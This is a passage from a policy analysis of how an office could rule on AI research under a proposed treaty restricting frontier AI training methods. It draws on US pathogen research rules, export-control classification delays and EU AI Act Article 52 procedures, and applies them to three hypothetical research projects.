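3. If the funding agency is seriously considering the proposal, they write a full assessment and a plan for keeping the work out of the banned group.
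4. A single federal review body studies both and makes a recommendation, if practicable within 90 days.
5. The agency decides. If it funds the project, the institution's review entity checks at least once a year that the scientist is following the plan.

The fourth step is very close to an advance ruling, because the federal body decides whether a doubtful project meets the definition of the banned kind. Under a note to the definition, reviewers weigh a project's contribution to medicines and vaccines against the possible harm, so two experiments with the same biological outcome could be classified differently. Anyone drafting AI categories should decide early whether a project's usefulness can affect its classification. If it can, the hospital group in project B has a much better case, and so does every company that can describe a medical use.

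The policy also gives a test for "potential". It covers outcomes that experts in the field would expect with a "non-trivial likelihood" and excludes those they think technically possible but highly unlikely. Applying the test still takes judgement, but a board knows whose judgement counts and roughly how probable the outcome must be. The draft treaty gives the Research Controls division no guidance on either point for "materially" or "dramatically".

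Scientists may still misjudge their projects, so the policy requires them to halt any project that at any point looks as if it may belong to the banned group, and to tell the institution and the funding agency within 24 hours. Failing to recognise and report such a result can lead to the loss of federal life-science funding for up to five years. The federal body may also audit up to a quarter of scientists' declarations that their work raises no concern. Without that audit, the whole procedure would depend on scientists' initial classification of their own projects.

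SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026), a news digest from the Society of Environmental Journalists, describes scientists who favour tighter rules but fear that the vague definitions could cause confusion. Infection Control Today's *Experts Question New Gain-of-Function Policy* (2026) reports warnings from other critics that the ban itself could leave the country less prepared for outbreaks.

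In late 2026 most of the new system was not yet operating. The government gave agencies 90 days to set up the federal review body and 120 days, until 17 November, to issue guidance to institutions. Institutions had 180 days, until mid-January 2027, to create their review entities. According to NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), the flagged projects stay paused until both the guidance and the review body are in place, when agencies can process them. On 24 November, a week after the guidance was due, Harvard Medical School still listed the projects as paused and told institutions to keep watching for guidance. The older Guidelines stayed in force, and their committees kept working as before. A government that banned some AI research before its ruling office was ready would also leave borderline projects paused, some for more than a year.

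The policy places few restrictions on computational research. Researchers may build models and software, and use them to design new biological agents, unless the work involves a country, institution or person of concern. For now, review begins when a proposal includes plans to make the designed agent, though the White House science office will convene a group to follow work that combines biology and AI. Research on training methods has no similar division between design and production, because a method is complete once somebody has written it down and tested it.

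### A review panel for AI grants at Stanford

Stanford University ran the closest trial of such a board in AI, the Ethics and Society Review, which Bernstein and colleagues described in 2021. The university tied grant money for AI research to a panel's review. As with NIH funding, this gives researchers who want a grant a reason to answer questions they might otherwise put off.

A Stanford-style panel would suit projects A and C, which a university team and a safety group might well run on grants. It would have no power over companies that pay for their own research, and these do much of the work that a ban would target. The panel also covered more than classification. Reviewers who discuss a project's ethics and its effects on society can suggest improvements without deciding whether the project is allowed, whereas a board under a research ban would have to approve the project, reject it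 or refer it to the national office.

### Sorting projects A, B and C

AI research could be sorted into four levels modelled on NIH's. A national office and the local board would both have to approve research that might give a better or cheaper way to train general-purpose models. This level would hold only doubtful cases, because work the treaty's division had already classed as banned would not reach it. The board alone would approve work that produces training inputs, such as data and automatically scored tasks. Researchers who study existing models without changing how anyone trains them would notify the board. Using established methods in another field, such as running a published image classifier on crop photographs, would be exempt.

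| Project | Level at the start | What would change it |
|---|---|---|
| A: pruning a language model to see what its parts do | Notice to the board | A result that makes training cheaper goes to the national office |
| B: training a scan-reading system on a tenth of the data | Board and national office | The board keeps it if the method works only on scans |
| C: a benchmark of long tasks with automatic scoring | Board approval, with conditions | Publishing the tasks and the scoring software needs a fresh approval |

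Only Project B would go to a national office at the start, even though its purpose is the most obviously harmless. Its engineers say in the proposal that they want to learn more from less data, so the board knows what success would look like. But it is unclear how to read the exemption for medical applications. The national office would give one answer, whereas if each hospital's board decided for itself, the same method could be legal in one city and restricted in another.

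Engineers in medical imaging publish so many new training methods that sending them all to the national office would soon overwhelm it. The board could therefore sort them first. If a method relies on the left and right halves of a brain scan looking much alike, it will do little for a language model, and the board can approve it. If it picks out the most informative examples in any collection, it should go to the national office. The board can usually tell which kind it is by reading the plan and asking the engineers, just as the biosafety committee could look up whether a bacterium already acquires a particular resistance.

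Project A could start the same day. The notice would list the results that would require the team to stop, as the 2026 pathogen policy does. Stopping does less good here than in biology, where a laboratory can lock an altered virus in a freezer, because the pruning team would already know its finding and could explain it to a colleague. Stopping would still keep the method out of print until the national office had ruled on it.

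Project C would not go to the national office under this scheme, and that may be too lenient. The board would let the group build the benchmark if it kept the tasks and scoring software private and ran the tests itself for developers and regulators. This form of containment keeps the tasks out of training data. But a company might be able to build similar tasks from a published description, and a board of academics may not know how much such tasks are worth to a developer. If that worried the national office, it could ask boards to refer any benchmark above a certain size.

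The notice level would also help catch small gains that add up, since each might go to a different board as a minor matter. If boards forwarded their notices, the national office could combine the gains and move a line of work to a higher level before the total became large.

All of this assumes that harm comes from publication, which is true for universities and hospitals. Inside a company that trains frontier models, a method can cause harm without anyone outside hearing of it, because the company can use it in its next training run. A pruning study that needs only a notice at a university should therefore need national approval at such a company.

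## What makes a ruling binding

Suppose the hospital group in project B receives a letter from the Research Controls division calling its training method unrestricted. Before the group spends a year on the method, it needs to know how much protection the letter gives. The division might change its mind, a national prosecutor might ignore the letter, or the method might turn out differently from the description in the request. How binding a ruling is depends on five questions:

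- Whom does it bind? It may commit only the office that issued it, or also other agencies, courts and foreign governments.
- On what facts does it rest? A ruling normally covers the project as the applicant described it.
- How long does it last?
- Can the office revoke it, and would a revocation affect work already done?
- Can anyone other than the applicant rely on it?

A ruling can be strong in some respects and weak in others. For example, it might bind every agency in a country but expire after six months and protect only the applicant.

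### From phone advice to a formal determination

American export controls offer several kinds of answer:

| Answer | What it settles | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Phone advice | Nothing formally | Everything, often including what the caller asked |
| BIS advisory opinion | How BIS reads its own rules for a described sale | Whether BIS will grant a licence, and whether another agency controls the item |
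| BIS classification | The item's category on the Commerce list | Whether the State Department controls the item |
| State jurisdiction determination | Which department licenses the item | Whether that department will grant a licence |

Phone advice is weak because it may leave neither side with a record of the facts the official relied on. BIS accepts requests for advisory opinions only in writing, so a call to the bureau cannot produce one.

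A classification is more formal, but even a formal ruling can be narrow. Some entries on the Commerce list cover parts that are "specially designed" for a listed item. A manufacturer can ask BIS to confirm that a part isn't specially designed, and BIS does so only if the Commerce, State and Defense departments all agree. Like an ordinary classification, this confirmation doesn't settle jurisdiction, even though State has agreed to it.

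A State determination settles jurisdiction, but State can get it wrong. The U.S. Department of Commerce Office of Inspector General's *Management of the Commerce Control List and Related Processes Should Be Improved* (2001) identified at least two cases in which State made an incorrect determination without consulting Commerce or Defense, which inconvenienced the exporters and cost them money.

An office that rules on AI research will also make mistakes, and it should decide beforehand who bears the consequences. If researchers lose all protection once the office discovers its error, a favourable ruling gives them little security. If they can carry on regardless, a method that undermines the cap on computation will keep improving. A reasonable compromise would be for corrections to take effect when the office notifies the applicant. The hospital group would then have to stop, but nobody could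 punish it for what it did before the notice.

### Article 52 of the EU AI Act

The European Union has the nearest procedure in AI law. Its AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" if training took more than 10²⁵ operations. That places the model in a class with "systemic risk", and its provider must then evaluate the model, report serious incidents and protect it against theft and attack. Under Article 52, the provider can argue that its model is an exception. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how this works:

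1. The provider estimates the total computation before it starts the main training run.
2. If the estimate is above the threshold, the provider must notify the Commission without delay, and within two weeks at most. It gives the number of operations to two significant figures and explains the estimate. If the estimate is below the threshold, the provider keeps monitoring the total.
3. The provider may attach arguments that the model poses no systemic risk. It should include any benchmark results it has, or forecasts of them.
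4. If the Commission intends to reject the arguments, it sends the provider a draft decision. The provider can respond and see its file.
5. The Commission accepts or rejects the arguments and gives reasons.

The procedure favours the Commission because a slow decision hurts the provider more. The provider has two weeks to notify, but the European Commission's *Article 52* page, which gives the text as of July 2026, contains no deadline for the Commission's reply. Submitting arguments does not suspend the provider's duties. If the Commission rejects the arguments, the duties apply from the moment the model met the condition for the class. If it accepts them, the duties end only when it informs the provider.

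The provider also has to supply evidence that "manifestly" calls the presumption into question. Promising safety measures doesn't help, because the European Commission considers that a model with safeguards still poses risks that the provider has to manage. An AI research office could treat safeguards the same way. If the hospital group promised to keep its method secret, the office could make that a condition of letting the work go ahead, but the promise would not make the method unrestricted.

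A favourable decision has no expiry date, but it depends on the facts the provider supplied. The provider must notify the Commission again if any of those facts changes substantially, or if it learns that the information was substantially incomplete, incorrect or misleading. The Commission can then reverse its decision. It can also put the model in the systemic-risk class later through designation, a separate procedure with other criteria. A provider that wants the Commission to reconsider a designation must wait at least six months and bring new reasons. If the Commission keeps the designation, the provider must wait another six months before asking again.

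High-impact capabilities are those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models, and the Commission expects that level to rise. This favors the provider, because a model that falls short today will probably fall further short next year if nobody improves it. Under a ban on AI research, the restrictions could instead become stricter over time. If the rules failed to catch small gains in efficiency, the division might have to tighten its categories, and a method it had cleared could become restricted without having changed.

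Other developers can learn little from these decisions. The Commission has to publish a list of models with systemic risk, while protecting trade secrets, but Article 52 doesn't require it to publish the arguments it accepts.

By December 2026 the procedure had had little time to produce serious disputes. According to EUbusiness, the Commission's enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026, and providers of models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

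Article 52 has a large gap as a guide to research rulings. The Act excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market, according to *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act*, from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. Classification under the guidelines also depends on what the finished model can do. A model trained with 10²⁴ operations that can only transcribe speech isn't general-purpose, even though it meets the Commission's numerical criterion. By the same reasoning, project B's scan reader would be a narrow model and raise no concern. Under the draft treaty on superintelligence, the result would depend on the training method instead.

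### When the research changes after approval

The Commission's rule on changed facts works well for computation, because a provider can keep a running total. The Commission also treats a model as one model from the start of its main training run through all later development by the same provider, so a provider can't escape the threshold by calling each stage a new model. A research office would need a similar rule, or a team could split one project into five follow-up studies, each too small to matter.

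In Scher and colleagues' article on training runs, the treaty's technical body approves a monitored run together with a set of small changes that the developer can make along the way. The developer reports any of these changes it makes. If monitoring reveals worrying capabilities, the technical body can pause that run or a whole class of runs.

The drafters don't extend these tools to research, but a ruling on project B could use them. It might let the engineers add patients, switch to a different scanner or adjust the network's settings without asking again. Adding radiologists' written reports to the training data would need a new ruling, because it would bring the method closer to language models.

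Unexpected results could be as much of a problem for project B as for project A. To deal with them, the ruling could set a stopping condition, a result that ends the permission. Such conditions are well suited to biology, where a virologist might agree to stop if an altered virus grew more than ten times as well as its parent. She would be measuring growth anyway, so she would soon know if the virus had passed the limit.

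A stopping condition for project B might read:

> The group may develop its method on medical scans. If the method matches standard training on any other kind of data with at most half as many examples, the group must stop and inform the national office within 24 hours.

The 24 hours come from the American pathogen policy of 2026. The choice of half takes some arithmetic to explain. The European Commission notes that training computation is typically proportional to a model's parameters multiplied by its training examples. A method that halved the examples a general model needed, without changing its size, would therefore cut the computation by about half. At the threefold yearly improvement that the treaty's drafters assume, that equals roughly eight months of progress. The hospital's tenfold saving, if it carried over to language models, would equal about two years of progress and reduce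 a 10²⁴ training run to 10²³. The saving would be smaller if the method went over each example many times.

The condition only works if somebody tries the method on other data, and the hospital has no reason to do so. Its engineers could finish the project and publish the method without triggering the condition, and a language-model developer could find out the following week that the method works on text. The national office could require the hospital to test the method on text, but that would be a study of whether the method makes general training cheaper, which is the kind of research the treaty restricts. It would be better for the office to run the test itself, in a monitored facility, before the hospital publishes.

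Small gains could also add up to more than the limit allows. Suppose an engineer tries the method on ordinary photographs and finds that it needs 60% of the usual examples, which is within the limit. A month later she improves the method, and it needs only 60% of the examples that the first version needed. That is also within the limit if compared with the first version, but the method now needs 36% of what standard training needs. The ruling must therefore define the standard method as of the day the office issues the ruling, and require every later version to be compared with that standard.

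False alarms are also likely. A method that gets more out of scarce data might do very well on a few thousand photographs but make no difference to a model trained on a large part of the internet. The hospital would then have to stop unnecessarily. The office could reduce this risk by specifying the test data and required accuracy in the ruling, which would also keep the engineers from choosing a convenient measure after seeing the results.

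Finally, the ruling should protect a group that stops and reports. If the hospital faced a penalty for the discovery, its engineers would have a strong reason never to look at photographs.

### What the draft agreement leaves open

The Research Controls division must answer researchers' questions, but the draft's article on research leaves most of the five questions about bindingness unanswered. Article III, which sets up the treaty's institutions, provides part of the answer. The division belongs to the technical body, which is under an Executive Council. Each council member can veto the technical body's decisions, and the initial members are the United States and China.

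It is unclear whether a letter to a hospital counts as such a decision. If it does, either government could overturn the letter, and Scher and colleagues set no time limit for a veto, so the hospital could never be sure its ruling was final. The drafters could solve this by giving council members a short period to object, after which the ruling would stand.

The draft also does not specify whether a favourable letter protects its holder from the technical body's emergency changes, which lapse after thirty days unless the council approves them. If the hospital received a favourable letter on 1 March, and an emergency change on 10 March restricted all methods that save training data, the hospital would presumably have to stop. The work would become legal again on 9 April if the council didn't approve the change.

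The procedure for ordinary changes also has a gap. Article VIII, on research, refers to Article III for the procedure, but Article III does not include Article VIII in its list of articles whose technical definitions the body can propose to change. Only the emergency power mentions research explicitly. This is probably an oversight, but a lawyer for a researcher under investigation could raise it.

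Whether the division's answers bind governments depends on the question. If the division classes a project as Banned, the country must prohibit it. The division has a weaker power, to "interpret and clarify", over whether a project is restricted in the first place. The hospital's question about the medical exemption falls under this power.

There is no deadline for an answer, and researchers cannot appeal. The closest they can come is to ask the division to change its definitions. The treaty's dispute procedure is open only to governments and covers how countries carry out the agreement. One government can question another's conduct, and the other must acknowledge the question within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. A hospital that disagreed with the division would have to persuade its own government to act, and that government would have no obvious procedure to use either, unless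 it sat on the council and could cast a veto.

### When national and international rulings conflict

Suppose the hospital's national agency calls the method exempt and the division calls it Banned. The country would have to stop the work to meet its treaty obligations, but it would be unfair to punish engineers who relied on their own government's letter. A workable rule would let the division decide whether the work may continue, and the national letter would protect the engineers from punishment until someone told them of the conflict.

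The opposite conflict is easier to resolve. If the division cleared a project that the national agency considered restricted, the hospital would still have to follow national law, because Article VIII does not prevent a country from restricting more than the treaty requires.

Some conflicts could come from vocabulary alone. Scher and colleagues use "restricted" for both Controlled and Banned research. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026), a paper on how to check compliance with the same draft, uses the word only for Banned research. If a national agency adopted the narrower meaning, it could truthfully call a project unrestricted in its letter even though the treaty required the country to monitor that project. Every ruling should therefore state which definition it applies.

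Other conflicts would come from delay. In 2001 the U.S. Department of Commerce Office of Inspector General found that Commerce took between six months and more than a year to add internationally agreed changes to its control list. It still had not added changes that a group of nuclear exporting countries had agreed in May 1999. An exporter could have received an answer that was correct under the American list but conflicted with what the United States had accepted abroad. An AI agency this slow could not adopt the treaty's emergency changes in time, since they can expire after thirty days.

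Agencies within one country can also fail to agree. Under a 1992 memorandum, Commerce was to license night-vision equipment, but by 2001 the departments were disputing this again. Licence applications stalled, and exporters did not know where to apply. The departments also disagreed about sixteen categories of equipment for use in space. The National Security Council was supposed to decide by April 2000 but had not done so by January 2001. If the hospital's two answers conflicted, it could face a similar wait unless the treaty named someone to decide and set a deadline.

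Export controls offer two models for resolving conflicts between countries. Until 1994 the United States and its allies coordinated controls through a committee called CoCom, in which members voted on certain exports and a single objection blocked the sale. The four groups that coordinated controls in 2001 left each member to decide how to carry out the group's agreements. Members told one another when they refused a licence, and in three of the groups they also promised not to approve an identical sale without first consulting the country that had refused it.

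The draft treaty resembles CoCom in that one council member can block the technical body. But the council's own proactive decisions require the United States and China to agree. If the American agency cleared a project at an American company and China objected, the council probably could not rule against the company without the American vote. China could then turn to sanctions or, if it had credible evidence that the company aimed to develop superintelligence in violation of the treaty, to the protective actions the draft permits as a last resort, which include cyberattacks. A company in a country without a council seat would lack this protection, because the United States and China could agree to overrule its government.

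A duty to consult would resolve many ordinary cases before they reached the council. If the division or any national agency had classed a method as restricted, another agency would have to contact it before clearing the same method. Recognising the same method would be difficult, because two shipments of a camera carry the same model number, but a hospital in Toronto and a university in Seoul could develop the same training technique under different names. The agencies would have to compare how the techniques work, so the duty would be useful only if each agency shared its technical reasons along with its verdict.

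## How long a ruling takes

A researcher who wants a ruling before starting work needs it soon, but the two American export offices, at the Commerce and State Departments, have often answered late. The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits for Congress, reported in *Export Controls* (2002) that Commerce met its limit of 14 calendar days for only 13% of the 12,457 classification requests it completed in fiscal years 1998 to 2001. Under 1996 National Security Council guidance, State had up to 95 days to decide which department controlled an item. It missed that limit in 62% of the 802 decisions it made between October 1997 and May 2001, and a quarter of them took twice as long as the limit.

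Commerce has since become much slower, although the Code of Federal Regulations still gives it 14 days to classify an item. Its average classification took 141 days in fiscal year 2022, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Annual Report to Congress Fiscal Year 2022*, and 201 days in fiscal year 2023, according to its *FY 2023 Annual Report*.

| Ruling and period | Limit | Time taken |
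|---|---|---|
| Commerce classification, fiscal years 1998–2001 | 14 days | median 39 days |
| Commerce classification, fiscal year 2000 | 14 days | average 41 days |
| Commerce classification, fiscal year 2022 | 14 days | average 141 days |
| Commerce classification, fiscal year 2023 | 14 days | average 201 days |
| State jurisdiction determination, October 1997–May 2001 | 95 days | median 118 days |

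The rows are not perfectly comparable. The 2000 average, from the U.S. Department of Commerce Office of Inspector General, leaves out encryption requests, which made up 1,100 of the 3,700 requests in 2023. Clearing out very old cases also raises an office's average for that year. But these factors can't fully explain a nearly fivefold increase. Demand doesn't explain it either, since requests on subjects other than encryption rose by only about a quarter between 2000 and 2023.

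State's recent performance on jurisdiction requests is harder to judge. When GAO later checked whether the departments had followed its advice, State had added no staff for these requests and was still missing its time limits. In 2013 the Directorate of Defense Trade Controls published monthly processing times for its other cases but left jurisdiction requests out. Miller (2025), in *DDTC Launches License Statistics Tracker*, describes a newer public tracker of licences for direct commercial sales. State seems to process licences fairly quickly, and an official quoted in Export Compliance Daily's *DDTC Denied Just 3 Korea Export Applications Over Last 3 Years* (2025) put the average for South Korea at 39 days. An office for AI research should publish its ruling times from the first month, because applicants plan around them and Congress or a treaty council needs them to find and fix delays.

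### Why the answers come late

The people who classify items at Commerce also process export licences, and they do the licences first. Companies need licences to fill orders, and an executive order sets strict time limits for processing them. The Inspector General pointed out in 2001 that the law also sets a time limit for classifications, but the reminder made little difference. In fiscal year 2023 the average licence took 38 days, including review by other departments, while the average classification took more than five times as long.

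The Research Controls division in the draft treaty could easily repeat this pattern. It would have to monitor Controlled Research as well as answer questions, and a suspicious result in a monitored project will look more urgent than a hospital's request for a ruling. The division could protect rulings from delay by assigning them to staff who do nothing else.

Incomplete requests also slow the work. Commerce officials told GAO that about 80% of classification requests required them to do additional research. For years their computer system could not stop the clock while they waited for an applicant to reply, so managers could not tell whether the official or the applicant had caused a delay. By 2002 Commerce had begun putting such requests on hold so that only its own time would count. This is fair to the officials, but it lets an official who is about to miss a deadline stop the clock by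 asking another question. An AI office could publish both the time it spent working on a request and the time the applicant waited.

At State, much of the delay came from consulting other departments. Commerce and Defense each had 45 days to give an opinion, but they took a median of 81 and 69 days, respectively. Defense had one official to run the whole process. When both replied, they disagreed 35% of the time, and State then needed a median of 51 extra days.

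Commerce mostly avoided this problem by classifying items without consulting State or Defense. It referred only 40 of its 12,457 classification requests to them. GAO identified at least 250 more that seemed to meet the criteria for referral, a finding Commerce disputed. Commerce officials said that more referrals would make it harder to answer on time. In one case, without a referral, Commerce classified a company's explosive detectors in a way that let the company export them to most countries without a licence. A competitor that had been getting licences from State for the same devices complained, and State ruled that the detectors had been under its control.

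So Commerce gave up some accuracy and was still late. For AI research, it is probably better to consult on only a few cases, chosen by a rule that officials can apply in minutes. The office might consult outside experts whenever a method could apply to general-purpose models. That rule would include project B and exclude a program that sorts crop photographs.

More money does not necessarily speed up rulings. GAO reported in 2025 that funding for the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had roughly doubled since 2013, and that its funded positions had grown from 403 to 585. BIS used the most recent increases mainly for controls on Russia and a new office for technology supply chains. Its *BIS FY2026 Congressional Budget Submission* (2025) requested 226 positions to expand enforcement and 19 for specialised engineers. Enforcement is easier to justify to a legislature than answering requests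 for rulings, and an AI agency would probably make the same choice unless its budget reserved money for rulings.

AI systems might eventually do some of the work. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 a handful of example items to classify. The results in its *Evaluating LLM Capabilities for Commodity Classification* were promising, although the model sometimes relied on hints in the questions. IAPS argues that checking a classification takes as much effort as making one, so a model saves no labour until it is at least as reliable as a human officer. Rulings on research would be harder to automate, because "dramatically" has no technical parameter to look up. Models could be used earlier to check whether requests are complete, since a mistake there would only lead to an unnecessary follow-up question.

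### Requests on hold

Some requests are put on hold while agencies settle a dispute. The dispute over space equipment began in March 1999, when control of commercial satellites and "related items" moved from Commerce to State. While the National Security Council considered which items were related, it had State stop processing the 33 affected jurisdiction requests. Most had been open since 1999. The departments announced in 2001 that they had settled the matter, but in September 2002 they were still writing the regulations.

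The companies kept exporting while they waited. Four told GAO they were using State's procedure, and a fifth was using Commerce's, as Commerce had advised. Neither department had issued written instructions for companies whose requests were on hold, so similar equipment left the country under different rules.

The same thing could happen to AI research if the United States and China disagreed about, say, whether methods for generating training data count as training methods. Every request that depended on the answer would stop, including the one for project C's benchmark. One university might pause its work while another carried on. A hold should therefore have an end date and written interim rules for everyone in the category.

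Government shutdowns also cause holds. During one described in FreightWaves' *Patience tried by export license backlog*, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had to put classification requests and advisory opinions on hold, and it expected a backlog afterwards. A 43-day shutdown in late 2025 slowed licence reviews, according to the BIS *Annual Report to Congress Fiscal Year 2025*. Rules for AI rulings need to state whether the time limit keeps running while the office is closed. If it does, and silence counts as approval, a shutdown could result in every pending project being approved by default.

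### How a queue grows

Under Little's law, a formula from the study of queues, the number of open cases in a steady queue equals the rate at which cases arrive multiplied by the average wait. If an AI office received 400 requests a year and the average wait were 39 days, the median at Commerce around 2000, it would have about 43 open cases at any time (400 ÷ 365 × 39). At State's median of 118 days, it would have about 129. The true numbers would probably be higher, because a few very slow cases would make the average waits longer than the medians.

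The formula gives about 1,300 open requests in 2022 and 2,000 in 2023 when applied to Commerce's own figures. These estimates are rough because the queue was not steady.

Waits grow quickly if the office cannot keep up. Suppose it can decide only 300 cases a year, about as many jurisdiction requests as the State Department expects to receive, while 400 still arrive. Its backlog would grow by 100 cases a year. The table assumes the office begins with 43 open cases and handles cases in order of arrival.

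| Time since the shortfall began | Open cases | Wait for a request filed then |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 43 | 52 days |
| 1 year | 143 | 174 days |
| 2 years | 243 | 296 days |
| 3 years | 343 | 417 days |

Within three years, the wait grows from under two months to more than a year. Raising the office's capacity to 400 cases a year at that point would only stop the backlog from growing. The office would have to decide 500 cases a year for another three years to return the backlog to its original size.

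A new office would also face its heaviest demand when it opened, because researchers with projects already under way would all need answers at once. If 400 of them applied in the first week, an office that decides 300 cases a year would take sixteen months to decide them all. The government could avoid this by opening the office some months before the ban takes effect, or by letting existing projects continue under a simple notice until the office rules on them.

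Review boards inside institutions have a different problem, which is their meeting schedule. Suppose a board meets once a month and requires submissions two weeks beforehand. A request that arrives just before the cut-off gets its answer in two weeks, and one that just misses it waits about six and a half, so the average is roughly a month. Any question the board can't settle at the meeting adds another month. Delegated review, which NIH has proposed for biosafety committees, would remove most of this wait for the easier cases, because a single member can review a proposal without waiting for a meeting.

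Project B would have to wait for both the board and the national office. If the board took a month to decide that the hospital's method might apply to language models, and the national office then took as long as Commerce did in 2023, the engineers would wait nearly eight months. Letting the board refer such a project on arrival, without meeting first, would save the first month.

### When the deadline passes

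The 1996 guidance included a default rule in case the consulted departments missed their deadline. State was to send Commerce and Defense an initial decision within 55 days of receiving a request, even if they had not replied. If neither objected within five days, the decision became final.

Silence therefore counted as consent, but only between government offices. If Defense replied late, it lost its say, and the exporter gained nothing it wasn't entitled to. The rule seems to have worked when State used it. Officials at Commerce and Defense told GAO that jurisdiction requests became a priority once an initial decision arrived. But State preferred to wait for their views, and most of the case files that GAO reviewed contained no record of an initial decision. In the files that did, State had taken more than 75 days to issue one. GAO recommended that State follow the guidance, and State refused.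 Busy officials can easily neglect a default that they have to trigger themselves, so an AI office's clock should start automatically when a complete request arrives.

Exporters faced a harsher default. An item generally stayed under State's control until State decided otherwise, and most items on State's list could not go to China. State eventually assigned 36% of the items to Commerce, so their owners had followed the stricter rules unnecessarily while they waited. One company waited more than a year, during which it could not compete for a significant contract in China, before State decided that its item belonged to Commerce.

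An AI office could instead treat silence as permission. This would put pressure on the office to rule on time, and a researcher would always know the latest possible start date. But some projects could then go ahead only because the office failed to review them in time. A company with one doubtful project could submit fifty harmless ones in the same week and hope that the office ran out of time. Under a milder version, silence would give the applicant the classification it proposed. This would at least put the applicant's claim on record, where a false statement could be punished, but applicants would propose the lightest category they could defend.

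When silence counts as refusal, a dangerous project cannot go ahead just because the office failed to answer. But the office loses nothing by being late. It can also stop a project without giving reasons, which leaves the researcher with no decision to appeal.

Suppose one in ten of the projects the office fails to reach would have turned out to be restricted. If silence means permission, one restricted project goes ahead for every nine harmless ones spared a further wait. Permission is the better default only if the restricted project does less harm than nine needless waits would. More generally, if a project has probability *p* of being restricted, the harm from a restricted project must be less than (1 − *p*)/*p* times the harm from a needless wait. At one in a hundred, a restricted project could do up to 99 times as much harm as a needless wait.

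Wrongly allowing a method to be published can do very great harm because nobody can recall it once other laboratories have copied it. If an office wrongly stops a hospital's project, it can apologise and let the work restart, though patients will have lost some months. Waiting can also do irreversible harm, since a doctoral student may lose a year of funding, but that harm falls on a few people and a government can compensate them. Refusal therefore looks like the right default for a method that might make general training ten times cheaper, even if the chance of that is small. Permission is reasonable for a study that could plausibly make training only 1% cheaper, provided that somebody keeps track of the combined gains from such studies.

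At a university, the default could treat experiments and publication differently. If the deadline passed without an answer, project A's team could begin its experiments but not publish or share any resulting method. The office's lateness would then delay the paper but not the experiments. This would be much less safe at a company that trains frontier models, which could use the method without publishing it. There, the work should not start if the office misses its deadline.

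Whichever default applies, a missed deadline should also move the case to someone else. The rules could require the office to pass it automatically to a named senior official, who would have fifteen days to decide. Under the US Code of Federal Regulations, exporters can ask the State Department for faster treatment after 45 days, but this does not guarantee them a decision date.

### Who pays for the wait

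The clearest recent evidence on the effects of delay comes from export licensing. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, surveyed American technology exporters in early 2026. In its report, *Delays and Uncertainty in the Export Licensing Process*, 56% of respondents reported average review times above 180 days, and 54% said they had lost business because of delays. Nearly nine in ten had foreign competitors with comparable products. The US-China Business Council's *Stagnated US export licensing regime eroding competitiveness with China* (2026) reports that 31% of surveyed companies had licences pending for one to two years.

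BIS's average for 2025 was 62 days. Part of the gap between that and the survey figures comes from who answered. CSIS had only 31 substantive responses, mostly from large semiconductor firms, and it warns that firms with bad experiences may have been more likely to reply. The council represents companies that trade with China, where licences seem to take longest. An average over some 30,500 applications can also look reasonable even if a few hundred important ones are left untouched. Transport Topics' *AI Chip Export Drive Stalls Inside Commerce Department* cites industry figures of 76 days for chip licences to allies in the first half of 2025, which suggests that chip licences were slower even when China was not involved.

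How much a wait harms an AI laboratory depends heavily on whether its rivals have to stop too. Suppose one country restricts research on its own, and a foreign laboratory keeps cutting the computation that training needs by a factor of three each year, the rate that the treaty's drafters assume. The foreign laboratory would need about 11% less computation after a 39-day wait, 30% less after 118 days and 45% less after 201 days. A domestic laboratory that then received a favourable ruling would be well behind, even though its work had been allowed all along. That would give its managers good reason to move the project abroad and the government good reason to rule quickly and leniently.

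If every country accepts the same limits by treaty, a delayed project loses much less ground. Such a treaty is also meant to slow progress on general-purpose AI, so some of the delay is no loss to the public. Delays still hurt people doing exempt work, and patients whose scans could have been read sooner are no better off because hospitals abroad are waiting too.

Even with equal limits, some countries could take longer than others to issue rulings. Firms in the CSIS survey that knew about foreign procedures usually reported that allied governments finished licence reviews within 60 days, while US reviews took six to twelve months or longer. If American researchers waited six months for a ruling and Chinese researchers waited one month, the Americans would soon accuse China of approving projects without proper review, and the accusation would be hard to disprove. The treaty could set one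 deadline for every national agency and require each to publish how long its rulings take and what share of requests it approves. An agency that answered every request within a week and approved nearly all of them would then stand out.

Delay would also undermine the treaty's thirty-day emergency changes. If a researcher asked on the first day whether such a change covered her project, and the office took even the 39 days that Commerce needed around 2000, the answer would arrive after the change had lapsed. Questions about emergency changes need much faster answers, perhaps given within three days and valid only until the change expires.

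Applicants can bear a long wait more easily if they know how long it will be. In 2002 companies complained to GAO that they could not find out from State what had happened to their requests. In 2026 several firms told CSIS that they had hired law firms, some of which had personal connections to BIS officials, to learn the status of an application. A university team can't afford that. Automatic notices when an official opens a file, consults another agency or stops the clock would cost the office very little and would give the team the same information as a large AI company.

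## Whether anyone can judge a project before it is done

A ruling on an AI project takes two skills. Officials have to interpret the rule, deciding whether a method falls under words like "dramatically". They also have to predict the result, because on the first day of a project there is often no method to judge. A good lawyer might know exactly what the rule covers but have no idea whether a pruning study will make training cheaper.

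### Reading the rule

The best evidence on how consistently experts read a rule comes from export controls, where the item usually exists and has a data sheet. In 1999 the U.S. Department of Commerce Office of Inspector General asked Defense Department analysts to check 103 items that Commerce had already classified. The analysts could not judge 20 of them because the files held too few documents. They disagreed with Commerce about five of the other 83, or 6%. They thought two of the five were not on Commerce's list at all and three belonged in a different category. Commerce eventually conceded one of those three.

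That is far below the 35% of jurisdiction cases in which Commerce and Defense gave State conflicting advice, probably because the cases were different. Nearly all of the 103 items came from a random sample of classification requests, and most were ordinary, whereas jurisdiction requests come from exporters who already have doubts. An AI office would mostly hear from researchers with doubts, so 35% is the better guide. Even three departments together often could not settle a hard case quickly. GAO reported that 18 of the 40 classification requests that Commerce referred to State and Defense needed a further review of jurisdiction.

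Officials can also understand the rule but get the facts wrong. In 1995 the Commerce Department decided that a report on the crash of a Chinese rocket carrying a satellite needed no export licence. It later admitted that the report belonged under the State Department's control, because the accident had occurred in part of the rocket, not in the satellite.

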